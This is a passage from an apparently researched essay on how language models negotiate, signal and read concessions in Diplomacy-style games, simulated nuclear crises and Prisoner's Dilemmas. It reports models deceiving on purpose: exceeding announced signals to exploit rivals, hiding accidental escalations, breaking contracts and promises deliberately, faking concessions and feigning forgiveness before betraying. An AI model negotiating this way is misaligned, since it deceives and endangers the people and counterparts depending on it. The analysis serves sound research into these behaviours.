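Negotiation can also make a model play worse. In Yao, Wang and colleagues' *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 finished a four-agent game with 17 supply centres when the agents couldn't negotiate and 10 when they could. Like most of the models tested, o1 is now well out of date. The supply-centre counts can't show whether o1 misunderstood the messages or just planned less carefully.

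### How people and models negotiate

To compare how people and models write, Li and colleagues had a language model label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used each tactic more tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the tactics may not have caused the gains, because players who used more tactics also wrote much more, and a player in a strong position may have more people to talk to.

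The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models write the next reply. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, especially in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts. Training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought the models closer to the human mix. The models never played a game, and the study measures how messages are written, not how anyone interprets them. A model could therefore learn to reassure an ally as often as people do without noticing when the ally needs it.

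*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the hypothesis that models training on Diplomacy increasingly propose peace, or a border zone free of troops, just before they attack. If that is right, experienced opponents should learn to treat such offers as warnings.

### Cooperate to Compete

Diplomacy demands so much planning that skill at negotiating can be hard to see in the results. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler conquest game based on Risk. Four players share a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private negotiation and send up to two troops to an opponent. The sender can't use these troops, so the only downside of sending them is that they strengthen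 a rival.

Forty people played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers replayed the same starting positions with models only, once with a random mix of six models and once to test Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | People | Mix of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
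| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Commitments kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People gave much less than they got. Gemini won about as often as people did while giving away far more, so generosity did not prevent a model from winning. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as less reliable than the models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini.

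These figures describe behaviour, but a further experiment gives some evidence of how the models interpreted one another. When the researchers told an agent to deceive where necessary, the share of its negotiations that included deception rose from 21% to 83%, and it kept fewer of its commitments. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Yet 93.8% of its negotiations ended in a deal, almost the same as before. The other models were apparently no more reluctant to deal with it, though they may have trusted those deals less.

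### How far the results carry over to real diplomacy

Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so allies eventually have a reason to betray each other. Suppose betraying an ally gains a player 3 once but loses them help worth 1 on each remaining turn. Betrayal is worthwhile once fewer than three turns remain. Governments rarely know which turn will be the last, and they usually have to deal with the same neighbours afterwards. In Cicero's league, players couldn't see one another's usernames, so someone who betrayed an ally could start the next game without the other players knowing. Rates of lying and betrayal from such games probably overstate how much a government could gain by doing the same.

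A game of Diplomacy doesn't have to end with one winner, however. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that experienced players often draw because they work together to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. States similarly combine against a rival that grows too strong. Cooperate to Compete is less like real diplomacy in this respect, since the first player to complete a secret goal wins.

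Moves in Diplomacy are also easier to interpret than the actions of governments. All orders become public at the end of each turn, so France knows that England supported its army and only has to guess why. A government may be unsure whether a rival's troops have withdrawn. Because every player wants supply centres, a program can estimate what England would gain by taking Paris. Cicero's designers also had 125,261 past games to learn how people play from. No comparable record exists for crises between states, and no common score measures what a leader would give up to avoid public humiliation.

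Negotiating skill learned in one game may not transfer even to a similar one. O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether an agent that learned to negotiate in Cooperate to Compete would do better at Diplomacy, although the two games are far more like each other than either is like talks between governments.

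## Restraint and concession in simulated nuclear crises

No two states have fought a nuclear war, so we have no record of how leaders interpret a concession during one. Researchers study such crises with wargames instead, and some now have language models play the leaders.

Early studies concentrated on how readily language models escalated. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents ran the foreign policies of imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated, often unpredictably, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as more aggressive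 than the experts and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. An agent with that limitation would have trouble telling a conciliatory withdrawal from a trap.

### A tournament of three models

Payne's own study looks more closely at how models interpret each other's moves. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

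On every turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only descriptions.

| Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Symbolic gestures of restraint; leaving forward outposts; complete surrender |
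| Return to start line | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 11 non-nuclear measures | 3 to 100 | Recalling an ambassador; border incursions; all-out conventional war |
| 5 nuclear steps | 125 to 450 | Moving tactical weapons forward; a strike on one military target |
| 4 larger nuclear steps | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes; threatening major cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | Attacking the capital and population centres |

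The side that took the higher-valued action gained territory roughly in proportion to the difference in value, and a lead of 5 points won the game. "Territory" stood for any strategic advantage that one side could gain only if the other side lost.

### What the signals conveyed

Payne reports that the models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time on average.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Did less |
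|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude kept its word mainly when little was at stake. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time below a value of 200, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Its private reasoning suggests that it sometimes did this on purpose. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a passage in which Claude expected its rival to count on more restraint and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

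Part of this pattern may come from Payne's measure, which counted an action as matching a signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. A state that announced the recall of its ambassador (10) and then sent troops across the border (50) would have matched its signal, but one that threatened a nuclear strike (350) and then carried out a single one (450) would not. The nuclear options are further apart, so a mismatch is easier to record there.

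The timing of the signals also limited what they could do. Payne calls them the only way to communicate within a turn in one appendix, but writes in another that opponents saw a signal only on the next turn, along with the action it accompanied. If the second description is right, a signal could not warn or reassure opponents before they moved, and could only affect the sender's reputation afterwards. The models also made conditional threats about later turns, which could have influenced an opponent in time. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 such threats, but without the rate for turns without a threat, this figure doesn't show whether the threats helped.

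### The options that nobody chose

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The models' mildest action was returning to the start line, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring discouraged large concessions, but it doesn't explain why the models never made even a symbolic one. A symbolic gesture is worth only 5 points less than returning to the start line, so it would have lost hardly any more territory. Since the models saw the descriptions but not the numbers, the word "concession" may have steered them away from making one more than the likely loss did.

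Any side that acted more mildly than its opponent lost territory, so GPT-5.2 often conceded in effect without choosing an explicit concession. When it played a copy of itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one of them slowly lost territory over 40 turns. Returning to the start line can also be a concession if it means giving up an advance.

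The finding is therefore evidence about whether models make explicit concessions, not whether they recognise them. The models never withdrew from an outpost or proposed a ceasefire, so they had no such moves to interpret. They might have welcomed a ceasefire proposal, suspected a trick or taken advantage of it. The study offers better evidence on how models interpreted restraint, meaning a milder action than the sender could have taken.

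### Restraint mistaken for weakness

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than its rivals in games without a deadline, and it lost all four. In games with a deadline, it was about as aggressive as its rivals and won six of eight. The win–loss records in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Wins–losses | Average action, deadline | Wins–losses |
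|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 6–0 | 198 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 0–4 | 200 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 1–3 | 180 | 3–5 |

In the games without a deadline, rivals learned that they could escalate against GPT-5.2 without much risk. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but did not change its approach. Claude correctly predicted what GPT-5.2 would do, but may have mistaken its motive for a lack of nerve or means to fight. GPT-5.2's private reasoning emphasised keeping the conflict from turning nuclear.

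On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's major cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

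A long record of restraint is poor evidence of what a player will do at a deadline. Suppose Gemini gives equal odds to GPT-5.2 being a player that never strikes and one that holds back until the deadline, then strikes 80% of the time. Both would behave the same way during the first 18 turns, so those turns don't change the odds, and the chance of a strike at the deadline stays at 40%. Gemini had noted in a different game that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but it still predicted only a threat.

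Restraint did not always provoke aggression. In a scenario where each side was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack, Claude doubted the intelligence, so it opened by returning to the start line. Gemini then de-escalated as well. This was the closest the tournament came to one side answering the other's gesture, but Claude later built up its position and won.

GPT-5.2 also misjudged Claude. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either didn't foresee how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, arguing that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and could not imagine a rival choosing to break its word. Claude's private reasoning supports Payne's view that Claude often did this deliberately. But GPT-5.2 could not see that reasoning, and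 the game did sometimes escalate moves beyond what the player had chosen.

### Accidents

Once a player chose a nuclear option, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would raise its action by one to three steps. The player learned of the accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher action. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering such an admission. Some tried to take advantage of the mistake. Gemini planned to use the impression that it took more risks than it really did, and Claude reasoned that an accident might make its next, deliberate step look like part of a plan. An admission might not have convinced the opponent, because an aggressor could also call a deliberate attack an accident. Pulling back on the next turn would have been more convincing, but it would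 have meant losing territory.

Payne found that opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression, and compared this to the human tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character rather than their circumstances. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having a "consistent escalation bias".

Whether this was an error depends on how the opponent usually behaved. Suppose accidents happen on 10% of turns and always make a state exceed its signal. If the state also exceeds its signal deliberately on 60% of the other turns, only about 16% of its unannounced escalations are accidents. If it does so on 5%, about 69% are. An observer should therefore give a usually reliable rival the benefit of the doubt, but has much less reason to do so with Claude at nuclear levels. In Payne's other example, Gemini remarked after an accident that Claude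 had exceeded its signals in four of the last five turns. Accidents alone were unlikely to produce that many, so Gemini's suspicion was reasonable.

The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the simulation's accident mechanism because it could only make actions more aggressive. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices from 950 and 725 to 1,000, the level for strategic nuclear war. The post also criticises Payne for describing GPT-5.2 as willing to reach that level.

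In one of these cases, an accident made an honest signal look deceptive. On its last turn against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but the accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne presents the turn as a surprise that exploited GPT-5.2's reputation for not following through. If Payne calculated the overall match rates from actions recorded after accidents, they also count some honest signals as deceptive.

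The post adds that the widely reported figure of 95% gives a misleading impression of how often models used nuclear weapons. That figure is the share of games in which anyone used one, and even the most aggressive model did so in at most 11% of its actions.

### What the game rewarded

The scenario prompts described how others would interpret restraint. In the alliance scenario, the prompt included the warning that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness". In another, a declining power was told that backing down would set off challenges around the world. When Claude wrote that it must not look weak, it was partly repeating its instructions. The tournament is therefore poor evidence that models would reach this view by themselves.

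The models' memory was similarly skewed. It included an opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, but kept any major nuclear escalation that went beyond the opponent's signal for ten turns or more. There was no such exception for unexpected restraint, so even a dramatic gesture of goodwill would have dropped out of the record after five turns.

The games also offered little reason to compromise. Every game produced a winner, and the two sides had no option to sign a settlement that both preferred to fighting on. In the contest over mineral deposits, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 won everything.

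*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which AI players managed a border crisis between two nuclear powers. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear weapons research, found that the players' goals seemed to make a large difference. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

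They ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Their games also let players describe their moves freely, while Payne's had them choose from a menu. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single version of one model, varying the goals and the type of move separately. The same experiment could test whether models recognise concessions. Researchers could script one side to withdraw from an outpost on a particular turn, then ask the model on the other side to explain the withdrawal before it replied.

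Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in models' training data. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts, like the secret part of the 1962 missile settlement, tend to stay out of the texts available for training.

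This explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete if League and Dawson's results hold up, because their players avoided war until the goal changed. Training may teach models coercive strategies that they use mainly when the goal is to win. Elbaum and Panter (2025) also found that instructions and design matter, since adding two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation throughout it.

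### Deadlines and small numbers

GPT-5.2 fought harder in games with a deadline, which is one of Payne's most striking results, but those games also used different scenarios. They concerned scarce minerals, a feared nuclear attack, the survival of a government and a military standoff, while the games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power. GPT-5.2 might have been responding to the threat of destruction in the prompt rather than to the deadline.

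Payne acknowledges this problem and gives some evidence against it. In earlier rounds of the feared-attack scenario, where the deadline was not enforced, GPT-5.2 still tended to de-escalate. This suggests that the deadline mattered, though a direct test would use the same wording with and without a deadline.

The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins in twelve games would be split this unevenly about 6% of the time. All three models have since been replaced, and no published study appears to have repeated the tournament with their successors. More runs would make the results more precise, but League and Dawson point out that repeating a test with the same model doesn't show whether that model is biased.

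### Other crisis simulations

Other simulations have ended differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, describes games with AI models that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining. Decisive victories were rare, and nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited. Payne's rules always produced a winner, so the difference may reflect the games more than the models.

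Some later tests leave even less room for concessions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has nine models choose a level of pressure from 0 (passing) to 10 (a nuclear launch), so the most conciliatory move available is to pass. Only one country has nuclear weapons, and it wins by launching them. The researchers varied only the language of the prompt, which makes its effect easier to isolate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

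Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026), published with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, presents a benchmark of nuclear-policy scenarios, including arms control, which gives models a reason to consider mutual restraint. But because the benchmark tests policy answers, it is better suited to measuring what models recommend than how they would interpret a rival's withdrawal over many turns.

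Free-form games could let models invent concessions that aren't on a preset menu, but someone then has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model makes those decisions, its wording determines what becomes real in the simulation, and the decisions can themselves drive escalation. A player might offer a dignified way out and fail only because the model running the game wrote that the other government ignored it. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI agents, but not to inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe.

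## Choosing a response when the meaning is uncertain

An agent often has to respond to a move before it knows what the move meant. It can still respond sensibly, because different explanations may call for the same response. It needs to list the possible explanations, estimate how probable each is, and work out what it would lose by acting on the wrong one.

The government whose rival pulled its troops back from the border had put the probability of a withdrawal at 0.38. After seeing the withdrawal, it put the probability that the rival is conciliatory at 0.63. Suppose it splits the 0.38 according to the rival's main reason for withdrawing.

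| Main reason | Probability beforehand | Probability after the withdrawal | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 0.10 | 26% | Give something up in return |
| Signal of peaceful intent | 0.09 | 24% | Make a similar move |
| Gesture of respect | 0.05 | 13% | Return the courtesy |
| Trap | 0.08 | 21% | Stay in position |
| Mistake, such as a misread order | 0.06 | 16% | Stay in position |

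If a government had to name one reason for the move, its best guess would be a concession, but that guess would probably be wrong. It can still decide whether to be friendly without knowing whether the move was a concession, a signal or a gesture, because all three come from a conciliatory rival and together make up the 63%.

An agent with a record of its opponent's behaviour can look at what usually follows a move, without working out the motive. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments on apologies, an apology predicted more cooperation from Claude Opus 4.8 but less from Mistral Large 3. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude then cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not.

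### The response threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a move is sincere. Compared with ignoring the move, answering it gains *G* if it is sincere and loses *L* if it is false. The average result of answering is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose the government can respond by withdrawing its own army or by pulling back a single patrol, which it could send out again the next day.

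| Response | *G* | *L* | Threshold | Average result at *p* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the army | 3 | 6 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Pull back one patrol | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The evidence justifies pulling back the patrol but not withdrawing the army. The government doesn't need exact values for *G* and *L*, because only their ratio matters. It should withdraw the army only if it thinks sincerity is more than twice as likely as deceit, but it can pull back the patrol if sincerity is more than half as likely as deceit.

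A response that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. When *p* is between 0.67 and 0.73, the government would gain on average by withdrawing the army but would gain more by pulling back the patrol. Withdrawing the army has the higher average result only when *p* exceeds 0.73.

### What a question is worth

The government could also ask the rival what the withdrawal means. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes that AI assistants should ask a question only if the value of asking, minus the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting at once. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh a question's expected benefit against the effort it demands of the user.

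If the rival always told the truth, the government could withdraw its army when the rival was sincere and do nothing otherwise. Its average result would be 0.63 × 3 = 1.89, compared with 0.45 for moving the patrol without asking, so asking would improve the average result by about 1.4.

But a hostile rival has a reason to lie. Suppose it claims to be sincere four times in five. A "yes" then raises *p* only to 0.68, and moving the patrol is still the best response. The question helps only when a hostile rival admits the truth, which happens about 7% of the time and saves the government a loss of 0.5. Asking is now worth only about 0.04, so the government should not ask if doing so would cause a loss larger than that.

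A question is also worthless if no answer would change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test that measures a question's value by how much worse an agent's plan could turn out without the answer. Some hidden facts in the test don't affect the plan, and a good agent doesn't ask about them.

The boy who asked Delega aloud whether he was resigning could trust the answer, because Delega would have gained little by pretending to offer a draw that the boy could refuse. But the question embarrassed Delega in front of the whole hall, and a quieter one would have spared him most of that. In bargaining, a question can also hurt the person who asks it. A buyer who asks whether $80 is really the lowest price shows that they are still interested at $80.

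### Whether language models ask when they should

Most of the evidence comes from models helping users, who want the model to understand them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was about who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in three film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

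This gap probably overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old (the newest is GPT-4.1), but newer ones behave similarly. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a simulated user who had a particular interpretation in mind. For example, "senior" employees might be the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. If a model guessed wrong, the user corrected it. Without special instructions, both models usually guessed.

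The table shows GPT-5.4's averages per conversation on general-knowledge questions. The score for irrelevant questions gives more weight to those asked late in a conversation.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
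| Guidance based on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask cut its wrong assumptions by about two-thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversations. The guidance in the last row, which the researchers developed by reviewing 600 earlier conversations, worked better, but most conversations still had at least one fault. Having the model ask whenever its guesses about the user's meaning varied too much produced slightly fewer faultless conversations than giving it no instructions.

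Wrong assumptions did these models little harm because the user always corrected them, but an opponent who benefits from a misunderstanding may not correct it. The problem may get worse in longer conversations, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test of ten models in which the tendency to ask too few questions grew as the dialogue went on.

Training may help a model learn when to ask for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for asking when a request is ambiguous, and grades each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. In a negotiation, the grading would need to allow for false replies from the opponent.

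### Answering with a small step

Pulling back the patrol limits the government's loss to 0.5 and also tests the rival. Suppose a conciliatory rival would reciprocate 90% of the time and a hostile one 40% of the time. If the rival reciprocates, *p* rises from 0.63 to 0.79, and withdrawing the army becomes the best response. If it doesn't, *p* falls to 0.22, and the government should stop. Osgood's plan for reducing tension relies on a series of such steps.

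Small steps take time, which a negotiator close to a deadline may not have. Moving patrols first also delays the larger gain from a full agreement. And a small response to a large concession can look like a snub, so the government should explain that it is willing to do more. The step must also be easy to undo. A patrol can return to its post, but a government that reveals where its forces are can't take the information back.

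### Agreeing on forms beforehand

Two parties can avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing in advance what counts as an offer, an acceptance or a resignation, as chess websites do with a resign button. But they may not foresee every situation. Explicit forms also remove deniability, so a seller who would hint at accepting $75 may be unwilling to enter $75 in a box marked "offer".

A message whose form makes its meaning clear can still be false. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an example in which two agents want incompatible arrangements of some blocks. Under the negotiation rules, they toss a coin and work together on the winner's arrangement. Each agent gains 2 on average if both are honest, but one can do better by pretending that another arrangement would also satisfy it.

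An explicit agreement doesn't ensure that anyone keeps it, either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acting as suppliers and customers made contracts with a cooperative program. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more as suppliers than the program did in that role, but they broke contracts with it in up to 42% of games. They broke them about as consistently when the terms were easier to meet. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'.

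### Forgiving errors

Some hostile moves are mistakes, so an agent that punishes every hostile move can ruin a good relationship. Researchers study this with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player occasionally makes a move it did not choose. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. When both players use it, a single error can make them retaliate against each other indefinitely. In the table, A defects by mistake in round 2 (C is cooperation and D is defection).

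| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tit for tat | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| B, tit for tat | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| A, contrite tit for tat | C | D (error) | C | C | C | C |
| B, contrite tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C | C |

With the rewards used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), the echo reduces each player's average from 3 to 2.5. Contrite tit for tat ends the echo quickly because A knows that its own error provoked B's defection, so it does not retaliate in round 4.

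Generous tit for tat instead ignores a share of the other side's defections, whatever caused them. If both players ignore one defection in four, an error leads to three retaliations on average before someone forgives. Ignoring more defections would end the retaliation sooner, but with these rewards, a player that ignores more than one in three makes it profitable for its opponent to defect every other round.

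In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and Pavlov using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit for tat did even better against players that had adapted, quickly restoring cooperation without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov, which changes its move after a low reward, did not do well.

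Never forgiving is worse than either kind of tit for tat. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, recalls a strategy that cooperated until its opponent's first defection and then defected forever. In Axelrod's second computer tournament, it came 52nd of 62, and last among the 39 strategies that never defected first. It had no way to announce its threat beforehand, so the threat could not deter opponents from trying a single defection.

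Contrition works only if the player at fault knows about the error. If A cooperates but B mistakes the move for a defection, B retaliates, and A sees an unprovoked attack. A has nothing to be contrite about, so it retaliates too. Misread gestures cause this kind of error, and generosity or an explanation is a better remedy.

Explanations seemed to help in an experiment by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), reported in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. Copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. After both players had defected, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. But agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

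### Fake concessions

An agent known for answering concessions gives its opponents a reason to fake them. As hostile rivals learn from the government's policy that withdrawals win favours, and make more of them, its estimate of 0.63 becomes too high and should fall towards 0.30. Once it drops below 0.33, even moving the patrol is no longer justified.

Programs have faked concessions for years. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that trained negotiation programs pretended to want a worthless item so they could "compromise" by giving it up. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a language model playing a seller reasoned that with a high opening price, "I can appear to make significant concessions".

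Current models are vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes tests against three manipulative sellers, including one that begged and one that insulted the buyer. Even GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort earned almost nothing against one of them. Against the insulting seller, a model trained only on economic results earned more than three times as much as the best general-purpose models.

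In the conquest game Cooperate to Compete, O'Neill and colleagues found that language models accepted the opening proposal in 67.6% of their deals and people in 56.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. In one game, a model pretended to forgive an opponent that had betrayed it, used the renewed alliance to get troops, then betrayed the opponent and won. But agents told to bargain harder or to seek more troops won almost as often as those told to deceive (30.9% of games against 32.7%), so deception gave little advantage over tougher bargaining.

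An agent can protect itself by limiting what any one response puts at risk. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules calculate every price and the language model only writes the messages. The paper cites an earlier finding that pretending to be desperate could raise a negotiator's payoff by 20%. That tactic should not change a price set by the rules. But if the rules match every concession with one of equal size, an opponent can still exploit them by starting with an inflated price.

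A deposit offers more protection. Axelrod discusses research on bonds, sometimes called hostages, which a party forfeits if it breaks its word. Suppose the rival deposits something worth 3 that the government keeps if the withdrawal proves false. The government's possible loss from withdrawing its army falls from 6 to 3, and the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so a full response is justified at 0.63. A hostile rival also has less to gain by cheating, so its willingness to make the deposit is some evidence of sincerity. But it is difficult to find someone both sides trust to hold the deposit and decide when the rival has forfeited it.

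Reputation can discourage fakes even between parties that will never meet again, if victims warn others. But an opponent can also build a good reputation to exploit it later, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "last-mile betrayal". An agent that loses 0.5 on each of ten small deals by honouring them can still come out ahead by breaking an eleventh for a gain of 6. A good record on small deals is therefore weak evidence that an opponent will honour a much larger one, and the amount at risk should grow slowly.

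Verification works better for actions than for motives. Satellites can confirm that troops have left but not why. Checking statements can also miss deception that relies on emphasis. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Country A led Country B to believe that A cared most about hydropower, and B gave way on irrigation, which A really wanted. A made few false statements, so counting them gave a deception score of 0.2. A measure of how far B's beliefs had moved from the truth gave 0.72. Country B could have protected itself by judging the deal by its value to B, not by how much A seemed to be giving up.

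These protections are more likely to be enough if an agent can stop cooperating with only the opponent that cheated. In the two-player games run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against an ordinary one, while two ordinary agents averaged 2.33 each. The deceptive agents did worse because their victims stopped cooperating. But they defected almost all the time, which made them easier to identify than an opponent that waits until the end to defect.

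The researchers also ran a four-player game in which some players had to maintain a resource that everyone could harvest. One deceiver played with three agents told not to exploit anyone. Those agents couldn't withhold the resource from the deceiver without losing it themselves. Allowing messages raised the deceiver's average from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered the others' average from 2.14 to 1.38.
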